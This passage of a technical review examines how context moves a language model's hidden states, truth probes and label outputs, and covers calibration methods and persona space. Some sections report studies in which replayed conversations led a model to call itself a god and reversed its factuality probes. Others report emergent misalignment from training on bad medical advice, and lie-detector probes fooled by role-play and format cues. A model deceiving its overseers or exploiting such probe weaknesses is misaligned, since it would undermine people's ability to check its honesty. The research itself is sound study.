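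OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training data, gave similar results. After about 100 billion tokens of training, the replacement raised the loss by 2.49 nats in Pythia-1.4B, 2.81 in Pythia-12B and 2.66 in OLMo-2. An increase of 2.5 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 12. The larger Pythia models predicted text better than the smaller ones with their own attention, but their losses were similar with the replacement. Much of the benefit of size therefore came from computation that depends on the context.

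### What a context mean leaves out

Subtracting a text's mean leaves the differences between its tokens, which are usually large. Song and Zhong note that the remainder in their analysis isn't negligible and contains information about individual tokens. Subtracting a separate mean for each token type removes more of the variation, but mainly in the early layers. Adler and colleagues found that token type explained 90 per cent of the variance at the start of GPT-2 and about 25 per cent near the end, when they gave every coordinate equal weight. In Gemma-2 the share fell from 85 to about 15 per cent.

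A context mean also doesn't show change within a text. If text A had the values 10 and 12 instead of 12 and 10, its mean would still be 11. A conversation that moves from cooking to law has a mean somewhere between the two topics, although the model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position. In most current models, a state can't depend on later tokens, so a context effect averaged over the whole conversation partly reflects text that could not have affected the early states.

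A shift of the mean also does not show whether a direction still has the same meaning. If a different opening makes a true and a false statement swap their scores on a factuality probe, the mean of the two scores stays the same, so the context mean does not move along the probe's direction.

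## Can a conversation move the zero point of a concept?

Suppose a probe classifies an answer as factual when the first coordinate of its hidden state exceeds 2. With an empty prompt, factual answers average 3 on this coordinate and non-factual ones average 1. A conversation could change these averages in several ways.

| Change | Factual | Non-factual | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
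| Shift | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Swap | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Rescaling | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Shift and swap | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The shift moves the zero point, so raising the threshold from 2 to 4 corrects for it. After the swap, the midpoint is still 2, so re-centring the scores changes nothing. Rescaling leaves each average on the correct side of the threshold but makes mistakes more common. If the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, rescaling lowers the probe's accuracy from 84 to 58 per cent, and no other threshold does better.

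### A format that moves the scores

Putting a statement into a chat message can produce something close to a pure shift. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe on plain true and false statements and applied it to statements in chat format. A true statement scored higher than a false one 92 per cent of the time at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, and 99 per cent of the time at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. These percentages depend on how the scores rank, not on a threshold, so they show that the direction still separated true from false even though the format had moved the scores.

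The researchers therefore compare models on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

calibrated score = (score − false average) / (true average − false average)

In the example above, a raw score of 2 becomes (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 before the shift, and a raw score of 4 becomes (4 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 0.5 after it. The formula also corrects for rescaling, but it doesn't work when a direction no longer separates true statements from false ones. In layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, the probe ranked chat-format statements no better than chance.

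Irrelevant text can also move a statement's score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied three probing methods to four models and found that contexts with no bearing on a sentence's truth had a sizeable effect on its position along the probes' directions. Moving a premise along such a direction also moved the sentences that depended on it.

### When the answers change places

Lampinen and colleagues found changes that moving the threshold cannot correct. They had a language model write a set of yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. They gave Gemma 3 27B every question twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and read the hidden state at the answer word. This gave them a state for the non-factual answer even where the model would never have produced that answer.

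They summarise the probe's scores as a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer)

If a conversation adds the same amount to the scores of both answers to a question, the margin stays the same, even if that amount differs from question to question. A general lean towards "yes" also cancels out, because "yes" is the factual answer to half of the questions. Rescaling can bring a positive margin closer to zero but not below it. A moving zero point therefore can't by itself cause a negative margin, which means that the non-factual answers outscore the factual ones overall.

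The simplest way to make the probe's margin negative was a short prompt announcing "opposite day", followed by two questions with absurdly wrong answers. Gemma then answered only 11.8 per cent of general factual questions correctly, compared with 99.0 per cent with an empty prompt. The margin of a similar probe for ethics also turned negative. The first probe might therefore have detected which answer suited the situation, which is normally the factual one.

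To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe on questions from both the empty prompt and opposite day. An example with a second coordinate shows why this could help. Suppose that factual answers lie at (3, 0.5) and non-factual ones at (1, −0.5), and that opposite day moves them to (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). A probe trained only in the empty prompt relies mainly on the first coordinate, where the gap is larger, and fails on opposite day. A probe trained in both contexts has to use the second coordinate, which separates the answers correctly in both.

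The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had produced them, though it had not. One, from an earlier study, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Even with the second probe, the margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for general questions. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

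| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

An appendix plots the factual and non-factual answers separately. In the consciousness conversation, all answers shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side, and the factual and non-factual answers about consciousness also swapped places. Re-centring would correct only the shift. An engineer who checked the probe only on general facts would miss the swap, because those answers kept their order.

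### What strengthens or weakens the swap

Lampinen and colleagues varied the conversation and the model to find out when the answers change places:

- **The model's own replies.** They repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma answer for itself. The result was similar, so the swap doesn't depend on another model's words.
- **An argument.** In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side that Gemma was playing.
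- **A correction.** At the end of the chakras conversation, they added a message asking for a review of the earlier replies, and a reply that criticised them. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back but didn't fully recover. The margin for general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.
- **Fiction.** When the user had asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversations.
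- **Model size.** The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B. The model answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty prompt, so the researchers couldn't test whether a conversation would reverse its answers.

Another steering test used a different direction, found from the hidden state just before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". In an empty prompt, pushing the state along this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often, but after the consciousness conversation it had roughly the same effect as in the empty prompt. The factuality margin had turned negative in both conversations, so a negative margin doesn't reliably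 predict that steering will work in reverse.

### How far context turns a truth vector

A probe's scores show movement along only one direction. To see the rest, one can draw a vector from the state for the false answer to the state for the true one. A common shift doesn't affect this vector. If context multiplies the vector's length by r and turns it by an angle θ, the gap along the original direction becomes

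new gap = old gap × r × cos θ

A turn of 60 degrees halves the gap if the length stays the same, and a turn of more than 90 degrees makes it negative. In the example at the start of the section, the swap is a turn of 180 degrees. Context can also lengthen the vector while making the old probe less useful. For example, if r = 1.16 and θ = 60 degrees, the gap falls to 58 per cent of its old value.

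Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured both quantities in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used statements about geography, politics, science, films and law, each with a relevant passage. For each statement, they wrote four prompts that told the model to support or refute it, with or without the passage. They took the model's state just before it began its response, and subtracted the state for the false response from the state for the true one.

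In all four models, the angle between the vectors with and without context was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle ones, and then stayed level or rose again. It was smallest near layer 15 in the Llama and Mistral models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, but it never reached zero. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway, and probes for truth usually performed poorly in the early layers, so the right angles there don't show that context changes the meaning of truth.

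The vectors' lengths changed less. Adarsh and colleagues report that the ratio of squared lengths in the last layer averaged between 0.85 and 1.34, depending on the model and the data. This corresponds to vectors between about 8 per cent shorter and 16 per cent longer.

Contradictory evidence turned the vector more than supporting evidence did. The table shows how many degrees further the last-layer vector turned with a relevant passage than with five kinds of random or mismatched text.

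| Model | Passage contradicts what the model learned | Passage agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

These measurements show how context alters the difference between two opposite responses, whichever is true, so they have less to do with truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. Swapping the true and false labels on a statement's responses would reverse both of its vectors, but would not change the angle between them or the ratio of their lengths. The prompts also told the model which response to give, so part of each vector may represent the instruction. However, Adarsh and colleagues showed that directions found by averaging such states can control the output. Pushing along them reversed the answers in nearly all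 cases in three models, but less reliably in Qwen3-4B.

### Relations that survive a change of context

Context could also move many concepts together without changing the relations between them. Hu and colleagues put about a thousand words into a neutral sentence and then into five others, and they stress how differently the words moved. The main direction of variation among the displacements accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of their variance. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and the displacements of concrete words tended to stay closer to the average direction.

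Their figures also imply that the words share a sizeable shift. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or typically about 38 to 50 degrees. If the displacements were unrelated, the angle would be about 90 degrees. Subtracting the average displacement would therefore remove much of the movement, but not the part specific to each word.

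That specific part is similar across models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model by taking a weighted average of other words' displacements in that model. They based the weights on how similarly the words moved in Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models they tested, the predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights.

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, examines the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and order, among other tasks. The researchers used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and uniformly scales one set of points to fit another, then measures the remaining mismatch. This mismatch averaged about 0.010 between tasks, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. In the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the main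 directions for one task usually accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variance in another. The numbers therefore keep much the same arrangement from task to task but occupy different parts of the space.

A fixed probe can fail even when the arrangement is stable. Procrustes analysis removes shifts, so it can give a perfect fit when every zero point has moved. It also allows rotations, which can hide a reversal. If the numbers lay in order along a line and a new context reversed their order, a half-turn would restore the match, but a probe for "large" would now give its highest score to the number 1. Similarly, swapping the factual and non-factual averages leaves the distance between them unchanged.

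### Changed belief, role-play or a faulty probe?

Lampinen and colleagues found swaps that could mean the model's beliefs had changed, that it was playing a role, or that the probe had never measured factuality. They favour the role-play explanation. A settled belief would be unlikely to reverse each time the speaker changes in an argument, and the labelled stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had apparently made the claims itself.

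Sturgeon and colleagues tested role-play more directly, using 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and character types. They compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, with falsehoods the character would have rejected. A prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. The prompt slightly raised the scores of the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones, but both still scored as false.

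Further training on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05 on the scale from false (0) to true (1). When challenged, the model defended them 14 per cent of the time. Training on bad medical advice had a larger effect. It can make a model misbehave well beyond medicine, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a Llama model trained this way, the scores of falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended 56 per cent of the false claims in a broader test, and its truth direction had turned by about 55 degrees. By comparison, the characters changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what the probe measured.

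This supports the view that models can play a role without changing their beliefs, but it doesn't explain why Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. That difference is probably not the reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's message. Other possible reasons are the length of the conversations, their topics and how the probes were trained.

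A faulty probe is harder to rule out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing probes, from eight methods, on 15 characters with false views, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. The paper counted an answer as true if it matched what the model says as its default assistant. The table shows how well four of these probes and a new one separated true answers from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, measured by AUROC (0.5 is guessing).

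| How the probe was trained | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks a format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

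In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a character prompt. If the character prompt moved the zero point by lowering every score by the same amount, a probe could separate the two groups without detecting truth. The second test removed this advantage by placing both answers after the same character prompt, and two of the probes fell below 0.5. In the third test, a prompt might require square brackets, while the correct answer had round ones and a wrong answer had square ones. The existing probes in the table nearly always scored the wrong answer higher, so they seem to track whether an answer follows the prompt more than whether it is true.

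The new probe avoided these failures because its training data included prompts that ordered the model to answer wrongly. Under that order, the true answer was both disobedient and unlikely, so the probe couldn't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe in much the same way, with opposite-day prompts, but it still reversed. The new probe's success shows that some direction can still separate true from false while the model plays a character. Such a direction may also have existed in the chakras conversation, but von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, not the long conversations in which chat models can drift from their default character.

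Passing all three tests for confounders doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks the intended concept either. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the format test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. It must have tracked something the tests didn't cover.

### How a shift in role can reverse the answers

A swap in factuality can result from a simple shift in something else. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model how examples in a prompt and steering vectors make a model adopt a persona. They work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the persona. Log-odds are 0 when p is one half, so zero is a natural neutral point. Their formula is

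log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1 − α)

where b is the model's initial leaning, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, under which evidence adds to the initial log-odds. If every example carried equal weight, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But each new example tends to add less than the one before, and the exponent 1 − α accounts for this. The steering term comes from the probe formula. If a probe's score w · h gives the log-odds up to a constant, adding m times a vector d to h changes the log-odds by m(w · d), whatever h is. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change in the initial log-odds.

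Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 with no examples, 0 with 16 and 4 with 64, so the probability of the persona rises from 2 to 50 to 98 per cent. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the neutral point from 16 examples to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 moves it to 36.

Suppose that the persona believes in chakras and gives the factual answer 5 per cent of the time, while the ordinary assistant gives it 95 per cent of the time. As the log-odds of the persona rise from −4 to 4, the probability of a factual answer falls from 93 to 7 per cent. A shift in the log-odds is therefore enough to swap which answer is more likely. A probe that tracks the more likely answer would reverse, even if the direction for the persona kept its meaning. This would reconcile the role-play reading with the negative margins, though Lampinen and colleagues didn't establish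 the mechanism behind them.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopathic one and one who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, and "yes" matched the persona for half of them. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. Its predictions of how many examples the model needs to reach the neutral point correlated with the actual numbers at 0.97. The formula describes averages over many questions, so it can't predict which individual answers will change.

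The formula doesn't hold for very strong steering, which no longer shifted the log-odds in proportion to its strength. Steering also had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. The formula's steering term is the same at every point in a conversation, so it can't account for the vector that pushed Gemma towards "yes" with an empty prompt and towards "no" after the chakras conversation. To explain that result, *a* would have to depend on the context and change sign.

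## What does a model answer when the input says nothing?

A model's answers also have a neutral point, which is easier to identify than one among its hidden states. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the neutral point is a probability of one half for each label. A blank review should produce these probabilities but usually doesn't, and how far they are from one half depends on the rest of the prompt.

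### A blank test item

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied the problem in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They gave it a few labelled examples followed by an unlabelled item, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the label words. Changing only the order of the examples could greatly change its accuracy. With one pair of film reviews in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled 88.5 per cent of test reviews correctly when the negative example came first, and 51.3 per cent when the positive one did.

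The bias arose because the model tended to favour the label that was most frequent among the examples, the label nearest the end of the prompt, and labels that are common words. When three positive examples preceded one negative example, nearly 90 per cent of its answers were negative. Together, these tendencies usually just shifted the model's output probabilities. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive, but it would have been right 94 per cent of the time if "positive" had required a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5.

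To estimate the shift without labelled test data, Zhao and colleagues kept the prompt and replaced the test item with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8 per cent positive. Other examples, another order or another format gave a different figure. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that the filler received for the same label. Here is the calculation for a review that GPT-3 rates 60 per cent positive:

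| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Review divided by filler | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The review's label flips from positive to negative. In log-odds, the filler scores ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48, so the neutral point moves from 0 to 0.48. The review scores 0.41, just below the new neutral point.

With four examples in the prompt, the correction raised the smaller GPT-3's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1 to 79.9 per cent. The 175-billion-parameter version gained little on the same task (93.6 to 94.3 per cent), but its accuracy at sorting news into four topics, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent.

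The method is still in use. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) runs the "N/A" prompt once for each possible label order, because each order may have its own neutral point.

### No filler is empty

Zhao and colleagues compared several fillers. The table shows accuracy on film reviews with one example and on news topics with none.

| Filler | Film reviews | News topics |
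|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| A string of random letters | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| Average of "N/A", a mask marker and the empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |

Every filler helped, but each gave a different neutral point. Fillers truly free of content should give the same one. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that calibrating with "N/A" left GPT-J slightly biased towards "positive" on sentiment tasks, and that a longer string of "N/A"s made this worse. Random English words didn't have this effect. An empty input can also produce a stock answer, as when GPT-J defined an empty string as a member of a group.

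Empty inputs cause more problems in tasks that compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examines a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both texts, the model leans towards "entailment", which is reasonable because the texts are now identical. The correction treats this response as a bias of the prompt, and it lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2 to 56.9 per cent.

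### Random words and real inputs

Fei and colleagues replaced the filler with random words from the task's own texts. A subject's vocabulary can favour a label by itself. Medical notes, for example, contain many words associated with "sick", even when the patient is healthy. GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when shown random words from a collection of tweets, although the collection had nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets. Random English words did not produce this bias, so a general filler would not have revealed it.

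Domain-context calibration takes random words from the task's texts, as many as an average text contains, and records the model's label probabilities for them. It averages these probabilities over 20 samples, then divides the probabilities for each real input by the averages, as before. Across the classification tasks tested, this raised the average macro-F1 score, which weights every class equally, by 20 per cent for GPT-J and 18 per cent for GPT-3. On three sets of tweets, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 56.0 uncorrected, 30.9 when corrected with "N/A" and 65.9 when corrected with random words from the tweets.

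Random words can still form accidental relations with each other or with the examples, so Zhou, Wan and colleagues dropped fillers. Their method, batch calibration, averages each label's score over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and subtracts that average from the label's score on each input. About ten inputs were enough for a good estimate. The table gives average accuracy on 13 tasks, with one example per class in the prompt.

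| What sets the neutral point | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| "N/A" | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Random words from the task | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Average over real inputs | 74.4% | 81.1% |

All three corrections make an assumption about how common each label is. Contextual calibration assumes the labels should have equal probabilities when there is no evidence. Domain-context calibration assumes the same when the input contains only words typical of a subject. That was reasonable for the balanced tweets, but if nine in ten tweets with such words were hateful, part of the model's lean toward "hateful" would be correct, and the method would remove it.

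Batch calibration depends most directly on the mix of inputs, because it takes the batch mean as its neutral point. Suppose good reviews have average log-odds of 3 and bad ones 1. In a balanced batch the mean is 2, halfway between them. If there are nine good reviews for every bad one, the mean rises to 2.8, and many good reviews fall below it. The neutral point should move down instead, because when most reviews are good, a doubtful one is more likely to be good. Averaging over a list of emotions had the same drawback.

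*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) explicitly assumes that the labels are equally common. If a model's overall probabilities of "positive" and "negative" are p(P) and p(N), the method predicts "positive" only when the ratio of the two probabilities for a given input exceeds p(P)/p(N), instead of 1. This threshold is meant to balance the labels overall, so it is wrong if one is actually more common.

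### How far a correction carries

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids the label-mix problem by using labelled data. It averages the log-probability of each answer option over a small set of questions in which every answer is correct equally often, then subtracts these averages from the log-probabilities on new questions. In the review example, this would put the neutral point at 2 whatever the mix in the test data. A set of 100 questions was generally enough.

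The tests covered 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families on yes/no questions, entailment and multiple-choice exams. The models leaned moderately towards "No" on the yes/no questions and strongly towards the label "1" on entailment. Their exam answers were more even. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were usually less biased. The table shows the accuracy of the base Llama3.1-8B on four of the ten datasets.

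| Task | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Batch | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes/no | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Everyday knowledge, yes/no | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| Entailment | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Humanities exams, four options | 52.5% | 42.5% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

"N/A" did best on this entailment task, so we can't predict every failure from the objection that "N/A" entails itself. It did worst on the exams, where the model had little bias to remove and the filler introduced new bias.

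Bhatt and Ivanova then took the correction from one setting and applied it in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias.

| What changed | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10.4%) |
| Model, within a family | 105 of 1,008 (10.4%) |
| Dataset, with the same type of question | 200 of 912 (21.9%) |

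The prompt formats differed only in whether they gave the question alone, with a one-line instruction, or with an instruction and two examples. Applying the neutral point from one format to another hardly changed accuracy, averaged over all such transfers. A neutral point measured under one prompt therefore poorly predicts the neutral point under another, even for the same model and questions.

The wording of a question can also shift a model's default answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two forms of the same questions, a neutral form with answers A and B and a yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

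*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) studies shifts so large that a model gives the same label to almost every input. It tests five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, three of which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When the labels were "circle" and "square" instead of "positive" and "negative", all five answered "circle" nearly every time. With "ancient" and "modern", the favoured label depended on the order of the examples. Three of the models almost always answered "ancient" when the two labels alternated, but all five leaned heavily towards "modern" when the examples were grouped by label.

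Guo and Yuan write every correction as a rule that picks the first label if the log-odds exceed a reference value c. The corrections differ only in how they set c. Guo and Yuan tried several of them on 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair, with eight examples in the prompt.

| Source of c | Answers balanced again |
|---|---|
| The same input without examples | 4 of 45 |
| Fillers such as "N/A" | 16 of 45 |
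| Random words from the task | 16 of 45 |
| Average over the test inputs | 45 of 45 |

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting the mean would leave some scores on each side of zero even if the scores were pure noise. The better evidence is that accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 cases. In those cases, the model still distinguished the inputs and only its zero point had moved. In the other nine, the centred scores contained no information about the input, so moving the zero point couldn't restore accuracy.

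Filler corrections failed mainly because they removed too little of the shift. If a filler's log-odds are 2 but real inputs average 5, subtracting 2 still leaves a lean of 3. Among the most severe cases, the correction never worked when the filler's log-odds were less than 55 per cent of the average for real inputs. The neutral point for a blank input can therefore differ from the neutral point for real text under the same prompt.

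All of these methods need a fixed list of answers. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the use of fillers to labels of several tokens by first adjusting each label's probability for its length. But when a model writes free text, there is no set of labels to calibrate, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out.

### From the answer back to the hidden state

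At the last layer, a shift in the answers is also a shift in the hidden states. In a model without output biases or a cap on its logits, the log-odds of two single-token labels are

(u₁ − u₂) · h

where u₁ and u₂ are their unembeddings and h is the final hidden state after normalisation. The average log-odds over a batch are therefore (u₁ − u₂) · m, where m is the batch's mean final state. Subtracting the average log-odds gives the same answers as subtracting m from every state, so batch calibration amounts to mean-centring, seen along a single direction. Contextual calibration with one filler similarly amounts to subtracting the filler's final state. If u₁ − u₂ is (1, −1), a filler at (3, 2) has log-odds of 1 and an input at (5, 4.5) has 0.5. Subtracting the filler's state leaves (2, 2.5), with log-odds of −0.5.

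These corrections can shift the boundary between the labels along u₁ − u₂ but can't rotate it. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that this direction often separates the classes poorly. The paper depicts contextual calibration as rotating the boundary, but dividing probabilities by constants only adds a constant to the log-odds, which shifts the boundary without rotating it. The paper's method averages the final states of 16 labelled examples per class and gives each new input the label of the nearest average. With two classes, the neutral points are those equally far from both averages. Across six models and ten datasets, this method scored about 20 per cent higher than the best method based on output probabilities.

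The identity holds only at the last layer, so it doesn't explain where the lean comes from. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) traced it to individual components of Llama-2 7B. They multiplied the vectors that feed-forward blocks can add to the residual stream by the unembeddings of the label words. The total favoured "positive" over "negative" and, by a wider margin, "good" over "bad". The model's answers without examples were skewed in the same way. They also found an attention head in layer 16 that attended mostly to the last example, whatever its label. Switching off components that favoured one label by nearly the same amount for every input improved accuracy on 12 datasets. Such components add a nearly constant vector, which would move the zero point.

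Guo and Yuan applied the unembeddings to the hidden states of every layer. In Llama-3, the difference between the labels stayed near zero until the last few layers. In one of the other models, some label pairs already differed strongly at the input. A difference near zero in a middle layer doesn't rule out a bias toward one label, since earlier layers may represent that bias along a direction that the unembeddings don't measure.

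Other researchers have changed hidden states to shift a model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studies models that write multiple-choice questions. It averages their hidden states separately for each position of the correct answer, and uses the difference between two averages to steer the model from one position to another. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) finds a direction for each of several biases that cues in a prompt can cause. Subtracting a fixed shift along that direction restored only 7 to 20 per cent of the answers that the cue had flipped, but a random direction restored under 5 per cent, so the directions do affect the answers.

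The closest quantitative link is Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which treats steering as a shift in log-odds. They usually got this shift only when they added the vector at one layer or a few. They also chose the vector themselves and didn't measure the shift that a prompt causes by itself. None of these studies compares how far a prompt moves the average state at a middle layer with how far it moves the answer to a blank input. Bhatt and Ivanova, who measured the output side most systematically, leave tracing the bias through the layers to future work.

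## Is a chat model's default character its neutral point?

A blank test item shows which answer a prompt favours by itself. Similarly, giving a chat model no instructions about its character shows which character its training favours, normally a helpful assistant. Compared with a broad range of roles, this default is extreme in one respect and ordinary in the others, so it isn't the middle of the range of characters the model can take on.

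### The default among hundreds of roles

Lu and colleagues mapped the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of another language model, which also wrote five prompts for each role.
2. They combined the five prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role.
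3. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all, and they dropped the last group.
4. They averaged the middle-layer hidden states over the remaining responses, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.
5. They subtracted the mean across the role vectors and ran a principal component analysis.

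They call the result a persona space. Its first component runs from roles such as the bard and the ghost to roles such as the evaluator and the consultant, and it ranks the roles in nearly the same order in all three models.

They then located the default on each of the ten leading components, using a scale on which the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. The default was close to an end only on the first component, where it was 0.03 away. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle.

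Those intermediate positions make the default a fairly typical role on these components, but not an especially central one, because most roles lie away from the ends. If 400 roles follow a bell curve along a component, the most extreme ones are about three standard deviations from the mean, and over 80 per cent of the roles are at least 0.27 from both ends. Its typicality fits the roles it most resembles, which include the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer.

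### An axis between two centres

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as

axis = mean state of the default − mean state of the fully played roles

The axis therefore joins two candidate centres, the default behaviour and an average over roles. It is the difference between two means, which stays the same whatever baseline is used, so it doesn't make either end the true zero.

At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in each model. Up to about half of the axis's squared length could therefore lie along other directions, so the default can also differ from the average role in ways that the first component does not capture.

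Models steered toward the role end of the axis still have character. When told to act as a debugger and steered away from the assistant, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience, instead of as Qwen. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

The main directions of persona space seem to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues took responses written by the chat version of Gemma and ran them through the base version, which has had no chat training. The base version's first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat version's, and the default responses again lay at one end of the first component. Because both versions processed the same texts, this shows that the base version represents assistant-like writing in a similar way, but not that it would write like an assistant by itself.

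Persona space also covers only part of what the hidden states represent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls it remarkably low-dimensional, since 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama explain 70 per cent of the variance among the roles.

These counts apply to averages over many responses. In 18,777 individual chat responses, the persona components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax, so a centre of persona space may not be a centre of the whole latent space.

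### How conversations move the model

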